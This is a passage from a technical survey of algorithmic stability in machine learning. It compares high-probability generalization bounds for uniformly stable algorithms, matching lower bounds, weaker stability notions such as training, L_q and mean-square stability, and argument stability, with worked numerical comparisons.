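The obstacle is now the M/√k term, which depends on the range of the losses. Feldman and Vondrák shrink the range by subtracting the mean and cutting off the values that are still large, which are rare because of stability. They repeat both steps recursively for about log n levels, and the final stability term is of order γ ln n ln(n/δ).

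For γ of order 1/√n, this is within logarithmic factors of the sampling error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had conjectured that regularized learning on convex problems, which uses a γ of that size, achieves its optimal expected rate with high probability too. The 2019 bound implies the conjecture up to a logarithmic factor. The 2018 bound implied only that the risk is within order n^(−1/3) of the best possible, instead of n^(−1/2).

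### The gap as a sum of weakly dependent terms

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms*, turned the problem into a question about sums. For each i, replace zᵢ by a fresh example zᵢ′, train on the new sample S⁽ⁱ⁾, and test the model on the discarded zᵢ. Averaging over zᵢ′ gives

gᵢ(S) = E′[R(S⁽ⁱ⁾) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), zᵢ)].

The replacement changes the risk and the loss by at most γ each, so the average of the gᵢ differs from the gap by at most 2γ. The gᵢ are easier to handle than the original terms for three reasons:

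- Given the other n − 1 examples, gᵢ has mean 0, because zᵢ is a fresh example for the model.
- Given zᵢ alone, the mean of gᵢ lies between −M and M.
- Changing any other example changes gᵢ by at most 2γ.

The mean of gᵢ given zᵢ depends only on zᵢ, so these n means are independent and behave like a sampling error. Subtracting each mean from its gᵢ leaves a term hᵢ that has mean 0 given zᵢ alone and also has mean 0 given all the other examples.

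McDiarmid's inequality does not use this double centring. Suppose the examples are fair random signs εᵢ, each 1 or −1, with sum T, and let hᵢ = γεᵢ(T − εᵢ). The hᵢ then add up to γ(T² − n). With n = 10,000, flipping one sign can change this sum by almost 40,000γ, but only if nearly all the signs agree. McDiarmid's inequality uses that figure for every flip, so it allows the standard deviation of the average of the hᵢ to be as large as 200γ. But |T| is typically about 100, so a flip typically changes the sum by about 400γ, and the standard deviation of the average is only 1.4γ.

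The example also shows why the confidence factor is ln(1/δ) rather than its square root. With probability about δ, |T| reaches order √(n ln(1/δ)). The average of the hᵢ contains T²/n, so it reaches order γ ln(1/δ).

To bound such sums in general, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy work with the p-th moment, ‖X‖ₚ = (E|X|^p)^(1/p), which for p = 2 is the root mean square. They group the examples into pairs, the pairs into fours and so on, and average out the dependence of each hᵢ on the other examples one level at a time. Going from blocks of size m to blocks of size 2m removes the dependence of hᵢ on m further examples, which changes hᵢ by at most order γ√(pm). Given everything outside a block of size m, the m changes in that block are independent with mean 0, so their sum is of order √(pm) · γ√(pm) = γpm. The n/m blocks together contribute order γpn at every level, and summing over about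 log₂ n levels gives the factor log n.

The 2019 proof also used a union bound, which put the n inside ln(n/δ). Adding moments avoids this, so the stability term in the 2020 bound is γ ln n ln(1/δ). The table gives the order of each stability term for M = 1, γ = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, with every unspecified constant set to 1.

| Source | Stability term | n = 10,000 | n = 1 million | n = 100 million |
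|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√(n ln(1/δ)) | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | √(Mγ ln(1/δ)) | 0.17 | 0.055 | 0.017 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ ln n ln(n/δ) | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.039 |
| Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2020 | γ ln n ln(1/δ) | 0.28 | 0.041 | 0.0055 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ ln(1/δ) | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.00030 |

On this rough comparison, the 2019 term is larger than the 2018 term until n passes 10 billion, despite its better rate.

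Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy asked whether the last log n factor could be removed. Researchers were still using bounds with that factor in May 2026, when Wang, Luo and colleagues applied one to training spread across many machines in *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD*.

### Removing the logarithm

In August 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen proved that, for every p ≥ 2,

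‖R − R̂‖ₚ ≤ 33pγ + M√(2p/n).

Their proof treats all the examples at once instead of level by level. It starts with the case where the examples are fair random signs εᵢ. Then hᵢ = εᵢqᵢ, where qᵢ depends only on the other signs and has mean 0. Let F be the sum of the hᵢ. If E[exp(t|F|)] is below a fixed constant for some t of order 1/(nγ), then the p-th moment of F is at most of order pnγ, as required. Elementary inequalities split this exponential into two factors. One involves the sum of the hᵢ², which McDiarmid's inequality bounds. The other is the expected product E[Πᵢ(1 + εᵢaᵢ)], where aᵢ is a small multiple of qᵢ.

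Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen bound the product by counting the fixed points of a random map from the 2ⁿ sign vectors to themselves. The i-th sign of the image of x is 1 if uᵢ ≤ aᵢ(x) and −1 otherwise, where uᵢ is drawn uniformly from [−1, 1] once and used for every x. The map sends x to itself with probability 2⁻ⁿΠᵢ(1 + xᵢaᵢ(x)), so the expected number of fixed points equals the expected product.

If every aᵢ is 0, the expected number of fixed points is 1. Otherwise it can be larger, but the map rarely has many. Suppose x and y are both fixed. At every position i where their signs differ, uᵢ must fall between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(y), which are close because flipping any other sign barely changes aᵢ. Summing the probabilities over all pairs shows that the expected number of fixed points is at most 2e + 1, or about 6.4, for every n.

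To extend the result to arbitrary data, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen pair each training example with an independent copy and flip a fair coin to choose which of the two enters the sample. Once the pairs are fixed, only the coin flips are random, so the result for signs applies. One of the two centring conditions no longer holds under the coin flips, but the correction is no larger than the main term.

In November Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen published a different proof that works directly with arbitrary data. It combines the effects of all pairs of examples in a single operator, weighting each pair by the square of its largest possible effect, so it again has no levels to add up. The resulting moment bound, 31pγ + 4M√(p/n), has a slightly smaller stability term and a larger sampling term. The proof also covers vectors, such as gradients.

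A further version replaces the loss bound in the main sampling term with the variance V of the trained model's loss on a fresh example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

84γ ln(e²/δ) + 2√(V ln(e²/δ)/n) + 4M ln(e²/δ)/n.

V is at most M times the risk, so a model with low risk has a small sampling error. If γ and the risk are both of order 1/n, so is the whole bound.

### What the bounds give in numbers

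Markov's inequality, applied to the p-th power of the gap, shows that the gap exceeds e times its p-th moment with probability at most e^(−p). Choosing p = ln(1/δ), which is allowed for δ up to about 0.135, turns the August result into

|R − R̂| ≤ e[33γ ln(1/δ) + M√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)].

(The published version has ln(e²/δ) in place of ln(1/δ). It holds for every δ but gives larger numbers.)

The November paper also bounds the root mean square of the gap by 2γ + √(4γ² + M²/(4n)). By Chebyshev's inequality, dividing this by √δ gives an alternative bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. Feldman and Vondrak had proved a second-moment bound of the same order in 2018.

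The next table compares these bounds on |R − R̂| for M = 1 and γ = 1/√n. The 2002 row uses the two-sided bound with γ.

| Bound | n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 | n = 1 million, δ = 0.05 | n = 100 million, δ = 0.05 | n = 100 million, δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model (Hoeffding) | 0.014 | 0.0014 | 0.00014 | 0.00027 |
| 2002 | 2.74 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 5.39 |
| 2020, with log n | 38.9 | 5.55 | 0.75 | 3.45 |
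| August 2026, without log n | 2.75 | 0.28 | 0.028 | 0.13 |
| Root mean square and Chebyshev | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0018 | 0.41 |

At δ = 0.05, the August bound is uninformative below about 76,000 examples and falls to 0.1 only at 7.6 million. If γ is above roughly 0.0037, the bound is uninformative at every sample size because the stability term alone exceeds 1.

The second-moment bound is much tighter at ordinary confidence levels and becomes informative at about 330 examples. With these constants, the August bound is tighter only when δ is below about 1 in 60,000. Failure probabilities that small matter mainly when one bound must cover thousands of algorithms or settings at once.

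For very stable algorithms, even the 2002 bound is tighter than the August bound. With γ = 1/n, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the 2002 bound is 0.041, the August bound is 0.093 and the second-moment bound is 0.023. At the same δ, with fewer than about 9,700 examples, the 2002 bound is tighter than the August bound for every γ.

### Matching lower bounds

Even a fixed model has the sampling error, and a model that mildly memorizes its sample has a gap of γ. According to Dewasurendra, Liu and Lu built a single uniformly stable algorithm in 2020 with a gap of order γ + M/√n with constant probability. This matches the upper bound at any fixed confidence level, but leaves open whether the factor ln(1/δ) on γ is necessary.

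The sum γ(T² − n) does have that factor, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy used a sum of this kind to show that their moment inequality is optimal up to a log n factor. However, a single term hᵢ of the sum can be as large as γ(n − 1), which is impossible for a learning algorithm whose losses stay between 0 and M.

One might try to build the same effect into a learning algorithm and clip the losses. Let each example be a random sign x with loss 1/2 − ax, where a = γT/2. Replacing one example changes T by at most 2, so the loss changes by at most γ. The risk is 1/2 and the training error is 1/2 − aT/n, so the gap is aT/n = γT²/(2n), which grows with T² as intended.

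However, a must stay between −1/2 and 1/2 to keep the loss between 0 and 1. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, a sample with T = 300 would give a = 1.5 and a gap of 0.045. Clipping a to 1/2 reduces the gap to 0.015, the same as for a fixed model with loss 1/2 − x/2. Dewasurendra points out that clipping generally removes the part of the gap that the construction was meant to produce, because it takes effect once ln(1/δ) exceeds order M²/(γ²n), which is also where γ ln(1/δ) starts to exceed the sampling error.

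In the failed attempt, the gap is the product of a large coefficient a, of order γ√(np), and a small training average T/n, of order √(p/n), where p = ln(1/δ). This product is of order γp. Dewasurendra obtains the same order from a coefficient of order γp and a training average of at least 1/4. Such a coefficient fits within the loss range whenever γp is below M, and the gap could not grow beyond that point.

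Any one random sign is extremely unlikely to reach an average of 1/4 over the training sample, so Dewasurendra gives each example a huge number of independent random signs, called features, so that one of them reaches that average with probability of order e^(−p/2). Let Tⱼ be the sum of feature j over the training sample, and let r = p/16. The feature's coefficient aⱼ is 0 until Tⱼ comes within 2r of n/4, then rises by γ/2 for each unit of Tⱼ, and stays at γr once Tⱼ reaches n/4. Replacing one example changes Tⱼ by at most 2, so aⱼ changes by at most γ.

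The loss then has to combine all the features. Adding up the terms aⱼxⱼ would not be stable, because one replacement can change many coefficients and the changes would accumulate. A maximum changes by no more than the largest change among its terms, but the maximum of the aⱼxⱼ tends to be positive even on fresh examples. Dewasurendra uses a symmetrized maximum,

H(x) = maxⱼ(aⱼxⱼ) − maxⱼ(−aⱼxⱼ).

Reversing every sign in x reverses the sign of H(x), so H has mean 0 on fresh examples and the risk is M/2 for every training sample. If only one feature has a nonzero coefficient, H(x) = aⱼxⱼ. So when a single feature crosses its threshold, the average of H over the training sample is of order γp. The loss contains −H/4, so it is lower on the training sample than on fresh examples by the same order.

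Each ramp width works for only one confidence level. To cover all levels with one algorithm, Dewasurendra uses groups of features whose ramp widths grow by factors of 4. Features with narrower ramps are too weak to cancel the effect, and those with wider ramps almost always stay at 0. The construction also adds a small memorized term and an ordinary random sign to the loss. For all sufficiently large n, and for every p from 1 up to a fixed fraction of n, the gap is at least a constant times min{M, γp + M√(p/n)} with probability at least e^(−p).

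The algorithm is highly artificial. With 10,000 examples, it needs more than 10^133 features. Real algorithms may well have smaller gaps, but proving this would require more information than γ and M, such as the curvature of the loss.

In November Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen extended the lower bound to every n and every p ≥ 1, with the constant 1/256. Their features are independent only in pairs, so the construction needs at most 2ⁿ different examples. The form of the best possible bound is therefore settled, but its constants are not. The stability term in the August bound is about 23,000 times the stability term in this lower bound. The range is much narrower at moderate confidence. With a million examples, γ = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the best possible bound lies between 0.001, the gap of the mild memorizer, and 0.018, the bound from Chebyshev's inequality.

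### Faster rates for excess risk

Any general bound on the gap must include a sampling error of order 1/√n, but the excess risk R(S) − R*, where R* is the lowest risk in the class, can be much smaller. If an algorithm returns the average of 10,000 numbers drawn uniformly from [0, 1], and the loss is squared distance, the training error typically differs from the risk by about 0.00075. The excess risk is the squared distance from the average to the true mean, which is about 0.0000083 on average, roughly 90 times smaller. This is because the gap includes all the sampling noise in one model's loss, while excess risk compares two models, so noise that affects both equally cancels.

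Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, exploit this through a Bernstein condition. In a slightly weaker form that Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen use, it requires a constant B such that every model w in the class has a best model u with

Var[ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(u, z)] ≤ B(R(w) − R*).

Nearly optimal models must therefore have nearly the same loss as a best model on most examples. In the averaging example, where the data have mean μ and variance σ², the variance of the loss difference is 4σ²(w − μ)² and the excess risk is (w − μ)², so B = 4σ², which is at most 1.

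The condition helps little when two models have nearly equal risk but often disagree. Suppose a label is 1 with probability 0.505, and the class contains only the two constant predictions. Always predicting 0 has an excess risk of 0.01, but the difference in loss has a variance of nearly 1, so B must be about 100. With 10,000 examples, B/n is 0.01, the same as 1/√n.

For ERM, the argument runs roughly as follows. Let E be the excess risk and write q for ln(1/δ). Ignoring constants, the stability error is γq and the sampling error of the difference in loss is √(BEq/n) + Mq/n, so E is at most the sum of the two. The square root is at most E/2 + Bq/(2n). Moving E/2 to the left-hand side gives a bound on E of order

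(γ + (M + B)/n) ln(1/δ).

If γ is of order 1/n, the excess risk is too. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy's bound had γ log n in place of γ, and Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's November paper removed the log n factor.

Curvature is a common way to satisfy the condition. Suppose the losses of two models differ by at most G times the distance between them, and the loss is λ-strongly convex, meaning it curves upward at least as much as the quadratic (λ/2)‖w‖². A model at distance D from the best one then has an excess risk of at least λD²/2, and its loss differs from the best model's by at most GD on any example. The Bernstein condition therefore holds with B = 2G²/λ.

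For such losses, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had shown in 2009 that the expected excess risk of ERM is of order G²/(λn). Markov's inequality turns this into a high-probability bound, but with a factor 1/δ. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy replaced 1/δ with log n ln(1/δ). The November paper proves a bound without log n,

R(S) − R* ≤ 1310G² ln(e²/δ)/(λn).

The new bound's large constant again makes it loose at moderate confidence. ERM's expected excess risk is at most its expected gap, and Feldman and Vondrák quote a stability constant of 4/(λn) for G = 1. Markov's inequality then bounds the excess risk by 80/(λn) at δ = 0.05, while the new bound gives about 6,500/(λn). The new bound is smaller only when δ is below about 1 in 3,300.

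In practice, algorithms only approximate the ERM. If the training error exceeds its minimum by Δ, the November bound grows by G√(2Δ/λ), so Δ must be of order 1/n² to preserve the 1/n rate. Projected subgradient descent, a standard method for losses that may have kinks, needs about n² steps to guarantee a Δ that small, which is on the order of 100 million steps for 10,000 examples. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy's analysis already required n² steps, and removing the logarithm does not reduce that number.

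## Can weaker definitions also give high-confidence bounds?

Uniform stability gives bounds that grow only logarithmically in 1/δ, but it fails for classifiers under the 0-1 loss and often for unbounded data. Many more algorithms satisfy hypothesis stability, but its bounds grow like 1/√δ. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári describe the older literature as split between these two kinds of bounds, as if logarithmic bounds required a worst-case definition such as uniform stability.

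A weaker definition can exclude the rare, very large gaps that cause the factor 1/√δ by limiting either how often large changes in loss occur or the higher moments of those changes.

### Allowing rare bad samples

Kutin and Niyogi took the first route in 2002. In their terms, an algorithm has weak hypothesis stability (γ, ν) if, for every position i, with probability at least 1 − ν over the sample and the replacement example,

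max_z |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)| ≤ γ.

Weak hypothesis stability is still measured at the worst possible test point, but a share ν of samples may violate the limit. This helps the majority rule, whose uniform-stability constant is 1. When labels are 1 with probability 0.6, the rule has weak hypothesis stability (0, ν), meaning that the limit is 0 and at most a share ν of samples violate it. At n = 1,001, ν is about 2 in 100 billion, and it falls roughly like e^(−0.02n) as n grows.

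Another case is a learner that tries to identify a finite set of words and returns every word labelled positive in its sample. Replacing one training example changes the returned set only if the word removed or added is positive and occurs nowhere else in the sample. If the rarest positive word has probability 0.01, this happens with probability below 1 in 10,000 for n = 1,000. ν depends on the distribution, so one cannot calculate it from the algorithm alone.

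Even this definition excludes some simple learners. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the correct label is 1 above 1/2 and −1 below. A learner places its threshold between the highest negative and the lowest positive training input, with the exact position depending on the average of all the inputs. It makes no training errors, and its hypothesis class has VC dimension 1. But almost any replacement of a training example shifts the threshold slightly, and the loss changes by 1 at points between the old and new thresholds. The definition takes the worst test point, so γ is 1.

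Kutin and Niyogi therefore measure changes only at the training examples. Each of these conditions must hold for every i with probability at least 1 − ν:

- Cross-validation stability: the losses of A(S) and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) at the entering example zᵢ′ differ by at most γ.
- Overlap stability: the average losses of A(S) and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) on the n − 1 examples they share differ by at most γ.

An algorithm that satisfies both the cross-validation condition and overlap stability has training stability (γ, ν). The threshold learner has it with γ = 0. It makes no errors on the shared examples, and its loss at the example that enters the training set changes only if the old threshold misclassified that example, which happens with probability about 1/(2n). Now suppose every label is 1 and a memorizer predicts 1 on its training inputs and 0 on all others. This memorizer has perfect overlap stability but fails the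 cross-validation condition, because its loss at an entering example drops from 1 to 0.

### From training stability to a bound on the gap

McDiarmid's inequality needs a limit on every possible change, so Kutin extended it. Suppose that replacing one example changes a function F of the sample by at most b/n, except with probability e^(−rn), and never by more than some fixed amount. Then for large enough n and for deviations τ up to some constant,

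P(|F − E[F]| ≥ τ) ≤ 4exp(−τ²n/(40b²)).

The exponent is 80 times smaller than McDiarmid's, which makes the deviations about nine times larger at the same confidence.

Theorem 4.4 of Kutin and Niyogi applies this inequality to the generalization gap. Three facts about an algorithm with training stability (γ, ν) go into the proof:

- The expected gap is at most γ + νM in absolute value. This follows from the renaming identity, since the change at the entering example is at most γ on ordinary samples and at most M on the others.
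- The training error changes by at most γ + M/n, except with probability ν. Overlap stability covers the shared examples, and the remaining example has weight 1/n.
- The risk changes by at most 2γ + 2M/n, except with probability 2nν.

The last fact takes more work, because cross-validation stability concerns only the entering example. Call a sample bad if more than a fraction 1/n of possible entering examples would each change the loss at that same example by more than γ. By Markov's inequality, a sample is bad with probability at most nν, so S and S⁽ⁱ⁾ are both good except with probability at most 2nν. Putting a test point z in position i gives the same trained model whether we start from S or S⁽ⁱ⁾. When both samples are good, the losses of A(S) and A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) at z are each within γ of that model's loss at z for all but a fraction 2/n of test points, so they are within 2γ of each other. The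 other test points add at most 2M/n to the change in risk.

Together, the gap changes by at most 3γ + 3M/n, except with probability (2n + 1)ν. With γ = b/n and ν = e^(−rn), the extended inequality gives

P(|R − R̂| > τ) ≤ 4exp(−τ²n/(1440(b + M)²)),

for large n and for τ between a lower limit of order 1/n and a constant. ERM needs only the cross-validation condition, because the lowest training error in a class can never change by more than M/n.

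The bound now depends logarithmically on 1/δ, but its constants are large. With b = M = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 159/√n, so it is uninformative below about 25,000 examples. The 2002 bound for uniform stability with γ = 1/n is about 4/√n.

### How rare the bad samples must be

The requirement that ν fall exponentially in n is severe, but any bound that shrinks exponentially in n at a fixed τ needs it. Suppose every label is 1, and an algorithm acts as the memorizer on a set of samples that has probability ν/2 and always predicts 1 on the other samples. The algorithm has weak hypothesis stability (0, ν), but its gap is 1 with probability ν/2, so no valid bound on the probability of a gap that large can be below ν/2.

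Many good algorithms do not meet this requirement. Kutin and Niyogi show that the maximum-margin classifier, which separates two classes by the widest possible margin, has weak hypothesis stability (0, ν). Here ν is 2/(n + 1) times the expected number of support vectors, the points that touch the margin. With 10 expected support vectors and n = 1,000 examples, ν is about 0.02. That gives a good bound on the expected generalization gap but not an exponential bound on its tail.

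The threshold learner doesn't meet it either, which contradicts one of their corollaries. The corollary states that when some model in the class makes no errors, ERM has cross-validation stability (0, e^(−rn)), with one r for all distributions, if and only if the VC dimension is finite. In this setting the learned model is always right on its training examples, so the smallest possible ν is the expected risk. For the threshold learner that is about 1/(2n), which is not exponentially small even though the VC dimension is 1. The equivalence is correct if ν may go to zero at any rate, but then Theorem 4.4 no longer applies.

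### Limiting higher moments

The other route keeps the fresh test point of hypothesis stability and replaces the mean by higher moments. Celisse and Guedj introduced the definition in 2016. For an algorithm that ignores the order of its examples, the L_q stability coefficient is

β_q = (E|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), z)|^q)^(1/q).

For q = 1 this is hypothesis stability. For q = 2 it is the square root of mean-square stability, which Kale, Kumar and Vassilvitskii used in 2011 to study cross-validation. The coefficients increase with q and never exceed the uniform-stability constant.

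Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári turned these coefficients into exponential bounds using a stronger, exponential form of the Efron–Stein inequality. The original inequality bounds the variance of a function F of the sample by the expected value of V = Σᵢ(F − F₋ᵢ)², where F₋ᵢ can be any function of the n − 1 examples other than the i-th. The exponential form bounds E[exp(λ(F − E[F]))] in terms of the exponential moments of V, so F is rarely far from its mean if V has a light tail. They applied it to the leave-one-out error and the risk, whose means differ by at most β₁.

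To keep the tail of V light, they assume that there are constants u and w such that, for every integer q ≥ 1,

2nβ²_{4q} + (2/n²) Σᵢ ‖ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), zᵢ)‖²_{4q} ≤ max(√(qu), qw),

where β is the coefficient for n − 1 examples. For losses between 0 and 1, if β_q does not increase with n, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R − R̂_loo| ≤ β₁ + 4√((nβ₂² + C₁)ln(4/δ)) + C₂ ln(4/δ),

where C₁ = a²(2.2u + 1.07w²), C₂ = (4/3)(1.46aw + 1/a), and one may choose any a > 0.

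If every β_q is 1/n, this bound is of order 1/√n for the best choice of a. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.36, while the plain hypothesis-stability bound is 0.08. The exponential bound is tighter only when δ is below about 1/900.

The moment condition is also hard to meet for classifiers. Under the 0-1 loss, if a deletion changes the prediction at a fresh point with probability ν, then β_q = ν^(1/q), which approaches 1 as q grows, however small ν is. For the majority rule, even if ν falls like e^(−0.02n), w must be about 70 or more for large n, or u must grow with n. The bound is informative at 95 per cent confidence only if w is below about 0.0025. Kutin and Niyogi's theorem covers this rule, so the moment condition is not always weaker than theirs.

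As with hypothesis stability, a bound on the training error also needs the change in loss at the removed example. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári add its moments,

(E|ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁻ⁱ), zᵢ)|^q)^(1/q).

They write γ_q for this quantity, although it concerns removal. The bound includes γ₁, which is pointwise hypothesis stability, along with β₁, and the growth condition also includes the higher moments of this quantity.

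### Ridge regression with unbounded responses

Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári's main example is ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize (1/n)Σᵢ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖². Ridge regression is not uniformly stable when the responses yᵢ are unbounded. But if the inputs xᵢ are bounded, β_q is at most κ/n times the q-th moment of y², where κ depends on λ and the size of the inputs. The leave-one-out error then differs from the risk by at most order ln(1/δ)/√n.

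The responses can be unbounded, but the moments of y⁴ may grow at most linearly in q. This excludes even normally distributed responses, for which the moments grow like q². A response whose size is the square root of the absolute value of a normal variable does meet the condition.

The bound is also loose. With responses of this kind, λ = 1 and inputs no longer than 1, its last term is about 1 at a million examples and 95 per cent confidence, which exceeds the mean squared response of 0.8. That term grows like 1/λ³ as the penalty shrinks, which Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári attribute to their simplified analysis. One can instead treat separately the event that some response exceeds a high threshold, but this gives larger constants and adds a factor of log n. Celisse and Guedj had already published a bound for ridge regression, but Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári found that its proof drops a term.

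### Data with only a few finite moments

Both the growth condition on β_q and Kontorovich's subgaussian diameter require all moments to be finite. Data with power-law tails, in which extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, have finite moments only up to some order. *Concentration Inequalities for General Functions of Heavy-Tailed Random Variables* (2024) extended the bounded-difference approach to all distributions with finite variance. Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability beyond bounded differences*, gave bounds that need only a finite p-th moment for some p.

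Their version of stability limits the effect of a replacement by a quantity that depends on the two examples exchanged:

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z)| ≤ γH(zᵢ, zᵢ′) for every S, zᵢ′ and z.

If H is always 1, this is uniform stability. Otherwise H may be unbounded, provided its p-th moment is finite for random zᵢ and zᵢ′. The loss bound M is replaced by the assumption that moving the test point from z to z′ changes a learned model's loss by at most γ′G(z, z′), where G also has a finite p-th moment.

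For p > 2, the probability that |R − R̂| exceeds t + γE[H] is then at most

C(nγ^p E[H^p] + γ′^p E[G^p]/n^(p−1))/t^p + 2exp(−ct²/(nγ²E[H²] + γ′²E[G²]/n)),

where C and c depend only on p. Moderate deviations follow the exponential term, as in McDiarmid's inequality, while very large ones follow the polynomial term.

The polynomial term reflects a real effect. An average of n heavy-tailed numbers can be off by t because just one of them is about nt, and the probability of that falls only polynomially in t. When the bound is stated for a failure probability δ, this term contributes a factor of δ^(−1/p). Reducing δ from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent multiplies that part of the bound by about 7 for p = 2, but by only about 1.5 for p = 10. If γ = 1/n and p = 4, the polynomial term dominates only when δ is below roughly 1/n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

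Uniform stability cannot cover averaging with absolute distance as the loss. Replacing zᵢ with zᵢ′ moves the average by |zᵢ − zᵢ′|/n, so γ = 1/n and H(zᵢ, zᵢ′) = |zᵢ − zᵢ′| for any data. With squared distance, the assumption fails on unbounded data because the change in loss also depends on how far the test point is from the average, while H may depend only on the exchanged pair. The L_q coefficients allow for this dependence because they average over the whole sample and the test point.

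The constants are again a weakness. For averaging with p = 4 and data of variance 1, the underlying inequality of Lei and colleagues requires about 6.5 million examples to bound the gap by 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence, while Steele's variance inequality combined with Chebyshev's requires about 18,000. The stability term is still of order γ√n, as in the 2002 bound, so γ must fall faster than 1/√n for it to vanish. The improvement to γ ln(1/δ) is known only for bounded losses.

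### Randomized algorithms and mean-square stability

A randomized algorithm also depends on a random seed ξ, which might set the order in which it processes the examples. One can average the loss over seeds and require the average to be uniformly stable, but gaps of opposite sign from different seeds can then cancel. Let all labels be 1, and let a coin flip decide whether the algorithm acts as the memorizer or as the contrary learner, which is wrong only on its training inputs. The average loss is 1/2 at every point for every sample, so its stability constant is 0, yet every run has a gap of 1 or −1.

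One can instead require stability for nearly every individual seed. This rules out such cases, but it is hard to prove for some common methods, such as stochastic gradient descent with shrinking step sizes. Yuan and Li (2023), in *L2-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, proposed a condition between the two. For every sample, replacement and test point,

E_ξ[(ℓ(A(S, ξ), z) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾, ξ), z))²] ≤ γ²,

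where both runs use the same seed. Squaring prevents cancellation, so the coin-flip algorithm has γ = 1. This mean-square stability averages only over seeds and takes the worst case over data, unlike the mean-square stability of Kale and colleagues, which averages over data.

Yuan and Li proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the mean absolute gap over seeds is of order γ ln n ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/n). Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the factor ln n and bounded the root mean square of the gap over seeds, which is at least as large as the mean absolute gap. They treat the loss at a test point as one vector with an entry for each seed, and measure its length by the root mean square of its entries. Mean-square stability is then ordinary uniform stability for vectors, which their concentration theorem covers.

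### Boosting confidence by choosing among runs

Neither result is a high-confidence statement about a single run. A user who runs the algorithm once can apply Chebyshev's inequality over seeds, but that brings back a factor 1/√δ. Yuan and Li avoid it with an additional procedure:

1. Split the data into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Run the algorithm K times on the training part with independent seeds.
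3. Return the run whose training error is closest to its held-out error.

They call this procedure "bagging-based", but it selects one run instead of averaging several, and all the runs use the same training part.

On the order of ln(1/δ) runs are enough. If the mean absolute gap over seeds is g for the given training part, then by Markov's inequality a run has a gap above e·g with probability at most 1/e, so all K runs do with probability at most e^(−K). This bound is about 5 per cent for three runs and 0.1 per cent for seven. If the held-out error of every run is within h of its risk, the selected run has a gap of at most e·g + 2h. By Hoeffding's inequality, h is of order M√(ln(K/δ)/m) for m held-out examples.

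The held-out error alone estimates the risk of each run to within h, without any stability assumption. The procedure additionally finds a run whose training error is close to its risk. It does not select for low risk, so it can choose a run with high training error and equally high risk over a lower-risk run with a slightly larger gap.

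## Should the change be measured in the loss or in the model?

The four main definitions all compare losses or averages of losses. Comparing the trained models is usually stricter, but the result doesn't depend on the loss later used to score them, and proofs can use the geometry of the space of models.

### Two meanings of "hypothesis stability"

The name "hypothesis stability" covers both approaches. Kearns and Ron define the distance between two classifiers h and h′ as the probability that they disagree on a fresh input, dist(h, h′) = P(h(x) ≠ h′(x)). In their sense, an algorithm has hypothesis stability (β₁, β₂) if

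P(dist(A(S), A(S⁻ⁱ)) ≥ β₂) ≤ β₁.

This distance does not depend on the correct labels, so it measures a change in the model. (The printed formula mistakenly compares h with the target function instead of h′.) Bousquet and Elisseeff use the expected absolute change in loss, which they call a "slightly modified version" of the earlier definition.

For binary classifiers under the 0-1 loss, the modification is slight. The loss changes by 1 wherever the prediction changes, so the expected distance equals the expected absolute change in loss, which is at most β₁ + β₂.

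The two definitions can give different results when there are more than two possible outputs, because the prediction can change while the loss stays the same. If the correct label is "cat" and the prediction changes from "dog" to "fox", the loss is 1 both times. In regression, if the correct value is 5 and the prediction changes from 4 to 6, the squared loss is also 1 both times.

### From a change in the model to a change in the loss

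Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*, named the model-based condition "argument stability", because the model is the argument of the loss function. An algorithm has uniform argument stability α if, for every sample, position and replacement example,

‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖ ≤ α.

In their setting, a model is a vector h that predicts the inner product ⟨h, x⟩ for an input x, and the norm is that of the function space containing h. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems* (Lei, 2022) applies the condition to parameter vectors and averages the distance over the algorithm's random choices.

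To convert argument stability into uniform stability, we need a limit on how quickly the loss changes with the model. A loss is L-Lipschitz if |ℓ(w, z) − ℓ(w′, z)| ≤ L‖w − w′‖ for all models w and w′ and every example z. If replacing one training example moves the model by at most α, the loss at any point changes by at most Lα, so an algorithm with uniform argument stability α has uniform stability γ ≤ Lα. Liu and colleagues split the constant into two factors, a bound B on the length of the inputs and a Lipschitz constant L for the loss as a function of the prediction. The prediction then changes by at most Bα and the loss by at most LBα. Bousquet and Elisseeff's margin bound uses the same conversion, with the slope 1/ρ of the ramp loss as the Lipschitz constant.

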